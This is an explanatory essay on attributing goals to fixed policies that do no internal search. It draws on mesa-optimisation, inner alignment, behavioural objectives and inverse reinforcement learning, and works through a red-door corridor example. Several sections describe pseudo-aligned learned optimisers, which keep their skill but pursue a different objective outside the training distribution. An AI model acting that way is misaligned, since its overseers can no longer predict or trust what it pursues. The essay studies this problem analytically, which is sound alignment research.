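# What goal does a fixed policy have? Attributing an objective to a policy that performs no internal search

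## Policies, search and objectives: the background

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A thermostat follows a simple policy that turns the heat on below the set temperature and off above it. A game-playing neural network's policy is much larger, with millions of numerical parameters that nobody chose by hand. When a policy reliably brings about some outcome, people tend to say that it has a goal, and in AI safety they ask whether that goal is the one its designers intended. This question has a fairly clear meaning if the system makes plans and ranks them, because something inside the system does the ranking. Many policies work without making plans, and for them it is much less clear what "goal" refers to.

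Reinforcement learning is the usual way to produce a policy. The designers write a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens in the task. One run of the task is an episode, and the total reward over an episode is the return. A learning algorithm runs the policy through many episodes and adjusts its parameters to raise the average return. The designers eventually stop training, freeze the parameters and put the policy to use. It is now a fixed policy, meaning that its rule no longer changes, however well or badly it performs.

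Training covers only some situations, and some more often than others. This mix is the training distribution, and the mix that occurs when the policy is used is the deployment distribution. Differences between them matter because two policies can earn exactly the same reward in every training episode and still act differently in a situation that never arose in training. No one could tell the two policies apart beforehand from their rewards alone.

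### Optimised to do, or optimising for

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, supplied most of the vocabulary for this problem. They distinguish a system's purpose, which is what it is optimised to do, from its goal, which is what it optimises for, "if it optimizes for anything at all". Every trained system has a purpose in this sense, since a learning algorithm shaped it to score well on something, but only an optimiser has a goal. A system counts as an optimiser only if it searches internally through a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or the like for ones that score high on an objective function, and itself contains an explicit representation of that function. Gradient descent, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, is an optimiser because it searches through parameter settings for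 ones that do better. A planning program that predicts where each plan leads and takes the best is also an optimiser.

A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well, but it is not an optimiser, because it runs no algorithm. Its designer did the searching, by going through possible tools until one held water. Hubinger and colleagues treat image classifiers similarly: training optimised them to make few errors, but in general they do not optimise anything themselves. The researchers also compare this to evolution, though only as a loose analogy. Evolution selected plants for reproductive fitness, and a plant just carries out the heuristics that survived. Humans are a product of the same selection, but they also plan, sometimes for goals that conflict with reproductive fitness, as when people decide not to have children.

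The bottle cap example shows that something can make an outcome far more likely without optimising for it. Under the 2019 definition, whether something is an optimiser depends on which algorithm it runs, so behaviour alone cannot settle the question. In an interview with Filan (2021), Evan Hubinger said that optimisation is notoriously hard to define and that the paper deliberately takes a mechanistic view of it.

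Training searches for a good policy, and sometimes the policy it finds is itself an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues call such a policy a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" was coined as the opposite of "meta") and the algorithm that trained it the base optimiser. The base objective, or training objective, is the criterion by which training selected the policy; in reinforcement learning it is usually the expected return. The mesa-objective, or internal objective, is the criterion the policy uses to choose among the candidates in its own search. Nobody writes the internal objective; training finds one that happened to produce good performance in the training environment.

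A mesa-optimiser's internal objective may differ from the training objective, and inner alignment is the problem of closing that gap. Outer alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the training objective and what the programmers intended. A mesa-optimiser is pseudo-aligned if its internal objective agrees with the training objective on the training data but not in all the situations it may meet later. In those situations it may remain just as skilful but use that skill to pursue the wrong outcome.

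All of this assumes that the policy performs search. Inner alignment is a relation between two objectives, and a policy that does not search has no internal objective, so the problem cannot arise for it. Hubinger and colleagues accept this, writing that "there need not always be a mesa-objective". The conclusion of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* adds that inner alignment is not a concern if mesa-optimisers are very unlikely to occur and nobody builds them on purpose. It also suggests that a learned algorithm without search may be preferable, because it might not push an objective to harmful extremes.

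This is hard to fault as a consequence of the definitions. It is less clear that the worry behind them disappears when there is no search, and a footnote in the paper leaves that question open. The paper's ultimate concern is optimisation towards a coherent but unsafe objective. The paper assumes that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but says it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

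### The red-door policy

The paper's own toy case is a maze. Every door in training happens to be red, and the agent earns 1 for reaching a door. On the training distribution, two different objectives then agree:

- $O_{\text{base}}$ = 1 if the agent reached a door, 0 otherwise
- $O_{\text{alt}}$ = 1 if the agent reached something red, 0 otherwise

In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the trained agent may head for the doors, head for the red objects, or fail to get anywhere. Hubinger and colleagues have a mesa-optimiser in mind, but the ambiguity does not depend on the agent being one, and a smaller version of the example can leave out search completely.

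An agent stands in the middle of a corridor. There is a door at one end, left or right with equal chance. The agent observes a single fact, the side on which the red thing lies, and moves one step left or right at a time. An episode ends when the agent reaches an end of the corridor or an object standing in it. Reaching the door earns 1 and anything else earns 0. In training the door is always red, and there is nothing else in the corridor. The policy that comes out of training is this table:

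| Observation | Action |
|---|---|
| Red thing on the left | Step left |
| Red thing on the right | Step right |

With two observations and two actions, only four such tables exist. The table that steps toward red earns 1 in every training episode. "Always left" and "always right" each find the door half the time, for an average of 0.5, and the table that steps away from red earns 0. A learning algorithm that tries all four and keeps the best will keep the table that steps toward red. The algorithm performs a search, with the training objective as its criterion, and finishes it before deployment begins. When the agent later sees red on its left, it steps left without evaluating a step to the right.

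The setting then changes so that the door is blue and a red box stands in the corridor, to the agent's left or right. The agent walks straight to the box every time, so in every episode it scores 0 by $O_{\text{base}}$ and still scores 1 by $O_{\text{alt}}$. (The table has no row for a corridor with nothing red in it, or with red on both sides, so it doesn't specify what the agent would do there.) To an observer, this behavior matches the paper's description of pseudo-alignment, since the agent competently goes to the wrong place, but it doesn't meet the paper's definition, because the table has no internal objective that could differ from the base objective.

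One might say the table "wants" the door, since training rewarded nothing else. But Hubinger and colleagues note that once training is finished, a system's output no longer depends on the training objective. The frozen table would be the same if the reward had been for touching red paint. One might instead say the table wants red things, since the agent reliably ends up at them. One might also say it wants only to step left when red is on the left and right when red is on the right, which is true but merely repeats the table. Or one might say it wants nothing, like the bottle cap.

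The table could have a twin that moves exactly as it does in this corridor, both before and after the door changes colour, but chooses its steps by search. The twin lists two options, walk left and walk right, predicts what it will reach in each case, scores the two predictions with $O_{\text{alt}}$ and takes the option with the higher score. It has an internal objective, and a programmer could find the line of code that holds it, reverse the score, and get an agent that plans its way to whatever is not red. The table has no such line, so the only way to change what the agent reaches is to change the steps it takes, row by row.

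### What counts as search

Few real networks are as easy to classify as the table and its twin. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the second part of the 2019 work, says it is hard to tell whether a given model is an optimiser, because the term has no general and precise definition and people can learn so little from a network's parameters. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo doubts that "internal search" has a clear meaning for neural networks at all. He also finds the other half of the definition, explicit representation, hard to pin down, because it is far from clear what a human brain explicitly represents, if anything.

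Monte Carlo tree search, which many game programs use to look ahead, and A*, a route-finding algorithm, are undisputed examples of search. Both generate candidates, evaluate them and use the evaluations to narrow down what to try next. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) start from this pattern, soon find that it leaves out most of what people do, and conclude that "we don't even know what 'search' is". A chess player looks for threats, because any good move has to deal with them, and so discards most legal moves without considering them. Someone planning a long trip knows that it will involve a flight and an airport before knowing much else about it. In both cases the person is considering constraints, or pieces of a simpler problem, and a researcher who looked inside a system that worked this way for a list of complete candidate plans would not find one.

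One response is that the definition is too narrow. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes selection processes, which can try out candidates and get feedback on them, from control processes such as a thermostat, which have to act as they go. The 2019 definition includes only selection processes, but Demski would rather count both as optimisation while treating them as very different things. *Optimisation*, an essay on selective and predictive processes, makes a similar distinction. When something is very good at achieving an outcome, predictions about how to achieve it may be guiding the behaviour, or selection may have shaped the behaviour to achieve it. The essay does not claim a perfect binary, since everything that works by prediction was itself produced by some process of selection. The red-door policy is a control process under Demski's distinction and a product of selection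 under the essay's, so the two agree at least on this easy case.

Another response is to read "search" as general problem solving, in which a search process takes the specification of any problem in some broad class and returns a plan that solves it. NicholasKees and janus stress that the target must then be an input to the process and cannot be built into it. This reading is stricter than the usual notion because it excludes a routine that tries out candidates but can only ever look for one thing, as the red-door twin does. It is also looser, because it includes methods that never try out a candidate. For example, the schoolbook procedure for solving simultaneous equations goes straight to the answer for any equations of the right form, and people who think of search as trial and evaluation find it odd to call that searching. The table does not perform search on either reading.

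Whether a network performs search may not have a yes-or-no answer. *clarifying mesa optimization* describes a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time to explore a tree of moves and relies on heuristics instead. Years of exploring such trees went into those heuristics, so the result approximates what a search would have found. According to the post, current networks are probably mostly like this, with bits of optimisation procedures mixed into a large stack of heuristics and no cut-off point at which search begins. The post also shows that a literal reading of the definition excludes very little. A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) has attention layers that scan many inputs and weight them by relevance, and one could insist on calling that a search.

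Even the corridor has a borderline case, in which the agent stores four numbers instead of two actions. For each observation, it stores a predicted return for stepping left and another for stepping right. These are 1 and 0 when red is on the left, and 0 and 1 when red is on the right. The agent steps in the direction with the higher number. It behaves exactly like the table, but taken literally, it lists its options, scores them and picks the best. Deep Q-networks, a family of game-playing agents, work like this on a much larger scale, and researchers who agree on every detail of the computation still disagree about whether it amounts to optimisation. The two-row table is a better test case because it stores no scores and so avoids this disagreement.

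A transformer language model produces each token in one pass through a fixed stack of layers. As NicholasKees and janus point out, this puts a hard cap on the number of sequential steps in a pass. A long tree search will not fit within that cap, though a shorter search might, and there is evidence of planning inside some networks. But a model that reasons in text before it acts can search across passes, because each pass reads what the earlier ones wrote. It can write down an option, work out what would follow, reject it and try another. The text then contains the search, and may also explicitly state the standard for choosing. Such a system is not a clear example of a policy without search, even if each of its passes is. Clear examples are lookup tables, reflex rules like the thermostat's, and networks that go from observation to action in one pass without comparing options in their layers.

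## The objective that behaviour appears to optimise

A lookup table has no internal objective, but an observer can still ask what objective its behaviour seems to serve. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* calls this the behavioural objective, defined informally as the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimise. Hubinger and colleagues also give a definition that sounds more exact, on which the behavioural objective is whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would recover. IRL starts from a policy, or from a record of what the policy did, and infers a reward function that would make this behaviour optimal or nearly so. Neither definition mentions search, so both apply to the red-door policy.

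The IRL version comes from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which proposes training a reward model on a user's feedback and then training an agent on that model's rewards. Even a correct reward model can produce a bad agent, because the rewards may be too sparse, the agent may explore too little, or training may stall. Leike and colleagues call the resulting mismatch the reward-result gap, defined as the difference between the reward model and the reward function the agent "seems to be optimizing", which is the one perfect IRL would recover from its policy. Hubinger and colleagues adopted this recovered reward function, gave it its own name, and treated a misaligned internal objective as one possible cause of the gap.

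Nobody can run "perfect IRL". When the 2019 work first appeared as a series of online posts, the text introduced this version with the words "more formally". One reader objected that it was extremely far from a formal definition, and the later text drops those words. The definition doesn't specify whether the agent acts optimally or can have biases, what counts as an action, or which reward to choose when several explain the data equally well. The last problem is probably the worst, because at least one reward always explains the behaviour perfectly, whatever the behaviour is.

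### Every policy is optimal for some reward

Take any policy $\pi$ that picks one action $\pi(o)$ for each observation $o$, and define

$$R_\pi(o,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(o)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

No policy can receive more than 1 per step under $R_\pi$, and $\pi$ receives 1 at every step. So $\pi$ has the highest possible average reward, and a policy that departs from it even once in a run averages less. This holds in every environment, because the proof uses no facts about the environment. If the objective is total reward per episode instead, and the agent's actions affect how long the episode lasts, a policy might collect more than $\pi$ by prolonging the episode. A reward of 0 for $\pi$'s action and −1 for any other fixes this. For a policy that randomises, a reward of 1 for every action it might take makes it optimal, though not uniquely so.

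For the red-door policy, $R_\pi$ is 1 for stepping left when red is on the left and for stepping right when red is on the right. The table that steps away from red is also optimal for its own reward, as are "always left" and "always right". Even a brick, whose only "action" is lying there, is optimal for a reward of 1 for lying there. Hubinger and colleagues accept that arguably every system has a behavioural objective, "including bricks and bottle caps". They add that a non-optimiser's behavioural objective may only be a reward of this kind, in which case knowing about it is "neither interesting nor useful".

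They credit the construction to Leike and colleagues, who used it to reassure designers that a suitable reward function exists for any behaviour they might want. Let $H$ be the set of histories, or sequences of observations and actions, in which an agent behaves as it should. If $H$ is not empty, one can reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history belongs to $H$, and any policy that is optimal for this reward will then behave well with certainty. A reward model may still be unable to learn this function. The guarantee is a problem for anyone trying to infer a reward from behaviour, because some reward function would fit whatever the behaviour was.

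$R_\pi$ is a poor attribution because it only rewrites the policy as a reward function, so it predicts nothing beyond the policy itself. Suppose an observer has only seen the red-door agent with red on its left. "It goes to red things" predicts that the agent will step right when red is on the right, and this prediction could be wrong. $R_\pi$ gives no prediction for that case until someone fills in its second row, which requires finding out what the policy does there.

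Other definitions depend on the behavioural objective. In *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, an agent is capability robust if it performs well on its behavioural objective even in deployment. It is intent aligned if the optimal policy for that objective takes no actions that humans would judge bad. If $R_\pi$ is allowed as the behavioural objective, every policy is capability robust, and intent alignment means only that the policy itself does nothing bad. In the corridor with the blue door and the red box, an agent whose behavioural objective is "reach something red" is still competent but has the wrong aim. If the objective is "reach the door", the agent has the right aim but has become incompetent. If the objective is $R_\pi$, neither failure has occurred.

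### Keeping the brick out

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) points out that any measure of goal-directedness has to avoid this trivial result. The paper mentions excluding the system's own actions from the reward or penalising complex rewards. One can also require a single reward to fit the system in many environments, or require the reward to improve predictions by some minimum amount. None of these four methods is enough by itself.

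Letting the reward depend on what the agent reaches, but not on the steps it takes, rules out $R_\pi$. Suppose the observer records only whether the agent touched something red. Up to rescaling, the possible rewards then favour touching red, favour not touching it, or are indifferent, and the red-door policy is optimal for the first. If the observer instead records which end of the corridor the agent reached, the same policy looks aimless, because it goes left half the time and right half the time, and "always left" would better serve a preference for the left end. MacDermott and colleagues list this dependence on the choice of variables as a limitation of their own measure, since a policy may be strongly directed at something that nobody recorded.

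Restricting objectives to outcomes does not rule out the brick. The brick can only do one thing, so nothing it could do would be better, and it is as optimal for "the brick orbits the moon" as for "the brick lies here". A further condition, which MacDermott and colleagues prove for their measure, is that a system has no goal concerning things it cannot affect. This rules out the brick, unless the observer counts rolling away as something it could have done. The restriction to outcomes also excludes some real goals that are about conduct. For example, a person may care about keeping a promise whatever the consequences. Actions and outcomes are also hard to separate for a language model, because its actions are the text it writes, and that text is often all the observer has.

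**A penalty on complex rewards.** $R_\pi$ needs an entry for every observation, so it grows with the policy, whereas "reach something red" stays the same length in a corridor or in a building with a thousand rooms. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) offers the share of states or transitions with non-zero reward as a measure of simplicity. Suppose the corridor runs three steps each way from the middle. The agent can move from five squares, and the red thing can be on either side, which makes ten situations with two possible steps in each. $R_\pi$ rewards ten of those twenty steps. "Reach something red" rewards only two, the last step to the red thing on each side, so a penalty on complex rewards favours it.

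Counting bits gives a different result. There are only four possible tables, so two bits are enough to specify the red-door policy, and "reach something red" is unlikely to be that short unless the observer's language already has a symbol for it. The observer therefore has to choose a language, since "red" is one word in English but a long specification in pixel values. The brick does well either way, because a reward for lying still is about as simple as rewards get. Excluding it would mean requiring the goal to have a shorter description than the policy, and the two-row table probably fails that test too. The sampling method in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* also has trouble with errors, because it counts a policy only if it is exactly optimal for a sampled reward, and real agents never are for any non-trivial reward. The suggested fix is to admit policies within some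 tolerance of the optimum, so the observer has to choose the tolerance too.

**One reward for many environments.** Requiring one reward to fit the policy's behaviour in many environments does not rule out $R_\pi$, because the policy is optimal for it in every environment. Hubinger and colleagues note the same about the bottle cap's objective. The requirement can rule out rewards over outcomes. The corridor with the blue door eliminates "reach the door" and leaves "reach something red". But if the agent's controls are swapped, so that the command "step left" moves it right, the table moves the agent away from the red thing. "Reach something red" fails in this corridor and "avoid red things" failed in the earlier ones, so no preference about red things fits all of them. Whether the red-door policy keeps its goal depends on whether the observer considers swapped controls a fair test.

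If someone kicks the brick, it stays where it lands. This counts against the goal "lie at this spot" (assuming the brick had the option of going back) but not against "lie still", so this repair excludes only some of the brick's supposed goals. MacDermott and colleagues see promise in the general idea and suggest that changing the environment might separate true goals, which continue to predict behaviour after the change, from spurious ones that happened to correlate with the true goals. They leave this to future work.

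**A minimum gain in prediction.** The observer can require a goal to predict behaviour better than random guessing by some minimum amount. Guessing gets half of the red-door agent's steps right, while "reach something red" gets all of them right in the corridors where the controls work normally. The brick has only one possible behaviour, so no reward can improve on the guess. Both results match intuition. However, $R_\pi$ also predicts every step of the red-door agent, so the observer still needs one of the other repairs to exclude it. MacDermott and colleagues combine a random baseline with rewards over outcomes. The result also depends on the choice of baseline. Someone who already has the two-row table can predict every step without thinking about goals, so "reach something red" adds nothing to it. The goal becomes useful when the policy is too large to write out or when nobody has seen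 all of it, which is the usual situation with neural networks.

### Whether search makes the objective meaningful

Hubinger and colleagues think that an optimiser is more likely than other systems to have a meaningful behavioural objective. They argue that an optimiser systematically selects outputs that score well on one internal objective, so its behaviour may look more like a coherent attempt to move the world in a particular direction. But they acknowledge in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherence. It is not hard to find systems that behave coherently without search, or systems that search but behave incoherently.

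Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, as Hubinger and colleagues mention in another context. A program that follows such rules without searching can make exactly the same moves as one that searches the game tree, and "don't lose" describes both equally well. A larger example is OpenAI Five, a set of agents that OpenAI built to play the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. In the 2021 interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger guessed that these agents were mostly heuristics, with little search and no very coherent internal objective. Hubinger still thought they clearly had a coherent behavioural objective, winning the game, because training had selected the heuristics for that. Hubinger was less sure about the thermostat, which "kind of" had a behavioural objective but was so simple that it was hard to say.

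The red-door twin, which lists its two options and scores them, would be a case of search without coherence if its scoring function were replaced with $R_\pi$. It would score each option by whether it matches the table's output and pick the one that scores higher. It would be an optimiser by the 2019 definition, but its internal objective would be as empty as the brick's.

These examples don't touch the weaker claim that search makes a meaningful objective more *likely*, for which there is a decent argument elsewhere in the same work. Suppose that an environment has $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training can apply a total amount of optimisation $P$, measured in bits (one bit halves the set of remaining candidates). It spends $f(x)$ of this on finding a policy that can itself apply $x$ bits in whatever situation it meets, and spreads the rest over the $N$ situations.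 Each situation then gets

$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

bits in total. As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks and the second does not, so in a varied environment it pays to have a policy that searches. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. Still, it suggests that if one reward fits a system's behaviour across a very wide range of situations, search is a plausible explanation.

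The swapped controls are a small example of this. If the original twin, which scores options by whether they reach red, has a correct model of the swapped controls, it predicts that "step left" will take it right, chooses accordingly and still reaches the red thing. The objective "reach something red" then fits the twin's behaviour in every corridor so far, but fits the table's behaviour only where the controls work normally.

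But the twin needs a correct model for this, as a commenter on the original post pointed out. The commenter doubted that the distinction between internal and behavioural objectives was important. A tree behaves as if it were maximising the sunlight on its leaves, and this description predicts its behaviour whether or not it does any internal search. A game-playing network with frozen parameters behaves as if it were maximising the score, and will still do so in new situations as long as what it learned generalises. A planner may do worse, because it relies on a learned model of the environment that may only make sense on the training distribution. Outside that distribution, the planner's internal objective can be a poor guide to what it will do. If the twin still has its old model of the controls, it plans a route to the red thing but walks away from it, exactly as the table does. An observer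 who had read its internal objective would have predicted that it would walk towards the red thing.

One of the paper's authors replied, without claiming to be sure, that describing almost any system as an agent with an objective will fail somewhere, and that the question is whether we can tell where. If we know that the system evaluates outcomes internally, we at least know what to check, and a bad world model is a failure that this view predicts. If we know only that the system looks as though it is optimising for something, it is unclear what that appearance depends on, and so when it will stop. This seems right to me for planners, but it is a reason to learn how a system works, and we can learn how the red-door table works without finding an objective in it. The author also conceded that the paper's later safety concerns basically carry over to coherent behavioural objectives. The commenter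 had concluded that people may need to worry more, since such objectives can arise in systems that do no search.

### Hubinger's case for a mechanistic definition

In the AXRP interview, Hubinger complained that behavioural definitions make it hard to say what training will produce, but did not claim that they are wrong. Researchers want to know how likely gradient descent is to find an optimiser, which depends partly on the inductive biases of the training process. These are tendencies to favour some solutions, such as simpler ones, over others that fit the data equally well, and they act on a network's internals. If "optimiser" means a system that performs search, researchers can ask how simple a search procedure is and whether gradient descent is likely to reach it. It is much less clear what to ask if the word means a system that people can usefully describe as optimising, because systems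 with very different internals could fit that description.

Hubinger also argues that a model's behaviour in training is not enough to identify its objective. The example is a variant of the red-door maze in which a green arrow marks the end of every training maze but stands somewhere in the middle of the later, larger ones. Only inductive biases determine whether training produces a model that goes to the end or one that goes to the arrow.

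Filan objected that it might be easier to reason about behaviour, because gradient descent mostly selects on behaviour and people could say little about the internals of networks. Hubinger agreed that gradient descent mostly selects on behaviour, and regarded this as a problem with how people train models.

The argument from inductive biases seems the stronger of the two. The maze example shows that behaviour *in training* is not enough to identify a model's objective. But a model that goes to the arrow and one that goes to the end behave differently in larger mazes, so they have different behavioural objectives if one counts all the mazes they could face, though nobody has observed them in the larger ones yet. Defining objectives in terms of search doesn't resolve the ambiguity for the red-door table, because the table has no internal objective.

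Even when a program does search, identifying its objective from the code requires checking what the code does with the score. Filan described a badly written maze program in which a variable called "my_utility" holds the length of the path and a function called "my_maximizer" minimises it, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that the program's real objective is the negative of the one the variable name suggests, and that an interpretability tool that showed only the names would mislead its user.

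Hubinger also acknowledged that the definition does not necessarily cover every model people should be concerned about, and that many models have no coherent search process and objective. One can still try to give a good mechanistic description of what those models do, but it need not include a goal.

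## Inverse reinforcement learning applied to the policy

Hubinger and colleagues defined the behavioural objective using "perfect" IRL. Nobody has a perfect IRL method, but researchers have worked out fairly precisely what an observer can learn about a reward from an agent's behaviour. In most applications the observer sees only some of the behaviour and must guess the rest. A frozen policy is an easier case, because anyone with its parameters can run it on any observation, and for the red-door policy reading two rows is enough. This removes sampling error, so if several rewards still fit, more data from the same environment will not distinguish between them.

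Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) begins with an agent that acts optimally in a known environment, and characterises all the rewards for which the agent's policy is optimal. There are usually a great many such rewards, a problem that Ng and Russell call degeneracy.

### Three cells and a red thing

Let the environment have finitely many cells, and let $R$ be a list with one number per cell, the reward for each step the agent spends there. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes a reward count for less the later it comes. For each action $a$, a matrix $P_a$ gives the probability of moving from any cell to any other. Suppose the policy takes the same action $a_1$ everywhere. The value of a cell is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever $a_1$ leads, so $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1}V$, which gives $V = (I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$. The policy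 is optimal exactly when no other action leads to cells of higher average value. That is the condition:

$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \ge 0 \quad\text{for every other action } a,$$

with one inequality for each cell.

Now shrink the corridor to three cells with the red thing in the right one. The red-door policy sees red on its right and always steps right. A step into the wall at either end leaves the agent where it is. Unlike in the earlier corridor, the episode never ends, so the agent goes on collecting the right cell's reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the values are

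$$V_{\text{right}} = 10\,r_{\text{right}},\qquad V_{\text{middle}} = r_{\text{middle}} + 9\,r_{\text{right}},\qquad V_{\text{left}} = r_{\text{left}} + 0.9\,r_{\text{middle}} + 8.1\,r_{\text{right}}.$$

In the right cell, staying must be at least as good as going back to the middle, so $V_{\text{right}} \ge V_{\text{middle}}$, which simplifies to $r_{\text{right}} \ge r_{\text{middle}}$. In the left cell, moving to the middle must be at least as good as staying, which simplifies to $r_{\text{left}} \le 0.1\,r_{\text{middle}} + 0.9\,r_{\text{right}}$. The inequality for the middle cell follows from these two.

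| Candidate goal | Left | Middle | Right | Fits the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the right cell | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Dislikes the left cell | −1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Indifferent to everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Likes the right cell most and the middle least | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Likes the middle cell | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Likes both ends equally | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

If the three numbers are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, about 32% of the draws satisfy both inequalities, so the policy rules out the rest. Knowing the whole policy also helps. The reward for both ends is ruled out only because the agent walks out of the left cell, and an observer who had watched only runs that start in the middle would never have seen it there.

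The rewards "dislikes the left cell" and "indifferent to everything" fit the policy because they make several actions equally good. An agent that only dislikes the left cell loses nothing by moving between the other two, and an indifferent agent loses nothing whatever it does. The observer could rule out both rewards by assuming that an agent with several equally good actions takes each of them some of the time. But that is an assumption about how goals produce behaviour, and it doesn't exclude much. An agent that dislikes the left cell and very slightly prefers the right cell to the middle still fits.

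Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from its rivals. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes a version in which the observer adds up, over all cells, how much worse the best alternative action is than the policy's action, then subtracts a penalty of $\lambda$ times the total size of the rewards. The observer chooses the reward with the highest result. In the corridor, the sum before the penalty is $3.8\,r_{\text{right}} - 1.8\,r_{\text{middle}} - 2\,r_{\text{left}}$. Suppose each reward must lie between −1 and 1. If $\lambda$ is between 2 and 3.8, the rule selects "likes the right cell". If $\lambda$ is below 1.8, it selects −1 for the left and middle cells and 1 for the right, which is the same preference on another scale. If $\lambda$ is above 3.8, it selects indifference.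 The rule gives the sensible answer over most of the range below 3.8, but the observer picks $\lambda$, and Amin and Singh acknowledge that any such selection rule is ultimately a heuristic.

### Which ambiguities matter

Several rewards can fit the same policy, and whether this matters depends on how the observer wants to use the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) formalises this. The ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that the observer's data cannot distinguish would give the same result in the intended application. If some would give different results, the ambiguity remains a problem however much of that data the observer has.

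Multiplying every reward by a positive number is harmless in any environment, as it only changes the units. Adding the same constant to every cell is harmless too if the agent runs forever. (In a corridor where the episode can end, a constant bonus per step is a reason to dawdle.)

A less obvious case is potential shaping. Assign each cell $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for every move from $s$ to $s'$. The agent later loses whatever it gains by entering a cell with a high $\Phi$, whether it leaves or stays. Take an indifferent agent and set $\Phi$ to 1 for the right cell and 0 elsewhere. The new reward is $0.9$ for moving from the middle to the right cell, $-0.1$ for each step the agent stays there and $-1$ for leaving. Starting from the middle, every route has a discounted total of 0, so the agent is still indifferent, even though the reward appears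 to favor arriving on the right. Potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment with the same discount factor.

This is true only if the reward is for the move the agent actually makes. Suppose the observer had instead assigned the same rewards to the *command* given in each cell, so that commanding "step right" in the middle cell earns 0.9. In the original corridor this makes no difference. If someone then swaps the controls, commanding "step right" in the middle cell takes the agent to the left cell and still earns 0.9. The formerly indifferent agent now has a reason to shuttle between the left and middle cells forever.

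Skalse and colleagues also identify a more damaging ambiguity called $S'$-redistribution. If a reward may depend on the cell where a move ends, the observer can change it without affecting the fit, as long as each action's average reward over its possible outcomes stays the same. In particular, the reward for an impossible move can be anything. With normal controls, an agent in the middle that commands "step right" never lands on the left, so a reward of 1,000 for doing so fits the policy as well as a reward of −1,000. With swapped controls, that command always lands the agent on the left. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for any choice of average rewards where the new dynamics differ from the old, some reward fits the old data equally well and gives those averages under the new dynamics. Swapping the controls changes the result of both commands in all three cells, so a reward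 inferred from the normal corridor need not constrain anything in the swapped one.

This theorem does not apply if the observer only allows rewards for being in a cell, as in the three-cell calculation. The inferred goal therefore depends heavily on which class of rewards the observer allows. That choice is easy to inspect in *GRACE* by Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), where a language model writes candidate rewards as short Python programs and revises them until they score an expert's states above other states. A reader can see from the program whether the reward depends on the command or on the place, though two readable programs can fit the same behaviour.

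Even rewards for cells can disagree about the best behavior after a small change to the environment. Suppose a wall separates the middle and right cells, with the agent on the left side of it. An agent that dislikes the left cell would wait in the middle, one with rewards of 0.5, 0 and 1 would wait on the left, and one that likes only the right cell would be indifferent. All three rewards fit the original policy. But if the only choice is between staying in the middle forever and staying on the right forever, choosing the right is safe under every admissible reward. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes measuring this difference by the worst-case loss an observer risks over all the rewards that fit. That loss is zero for the choice between middle and right, and large for the walled corridor.

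### Letting the observer choose the environments

The walled corridor could also serve as an experiment. If an observer sees an optimal agent wait in the middle there, the observer can rule out the reward that favours the left cell. Amin and Singh study how much such experiments can reveal. They set aside differences of scale and offset, which they call representational unidentifiability, and the fact that a reward indifferent between all outcomes is consistent with any behaviour. They show that an observer who can choose any dynamics can eliminate the remaining ambiguity, called experimental unidentifiability, to any desired precision.

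Their procedure first pairs up the cells and builds an environment in which one action keeps the agent in its cell and the other takes it to the partner cell. An optimal agent's choices show which cell of each pair it prefers. Each round halves the candidates until the best cell is left, and a similar search finds the worst. In each remaining cell, the observer then offers the agent a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble that leads to the worst cell with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. Adjusting $\alpha$ by binary search locates that cell's reward between the two extremes. For example, if the right cell is best and the left is worst, a fifty-fifty gamble distinguishes an agent that values the middle cell at 0 from one that values it at 0.9, though both step right in the original corridor. For $d$ cells and a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, the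 number of environments grows only as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$.

Experimenters can rarely choose the laws of motion, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only place walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One cell was worth 10 to the agent and five were worth 1. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and selection rule left an error of more than 5 in the inferred reward for at least one cell. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) continues this work, with the aim of inferring rewards that generalise to new tasks.

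All of this assumes that the agent acts optimally for the same reward in every environment the observer builds. When the walls move, the agent has to work out a new best policy. The red-door twin, which predicts where each step leads and scores the prediction, can do that if its model of the new environment is correct, but the table can't because its two rows stay the same.

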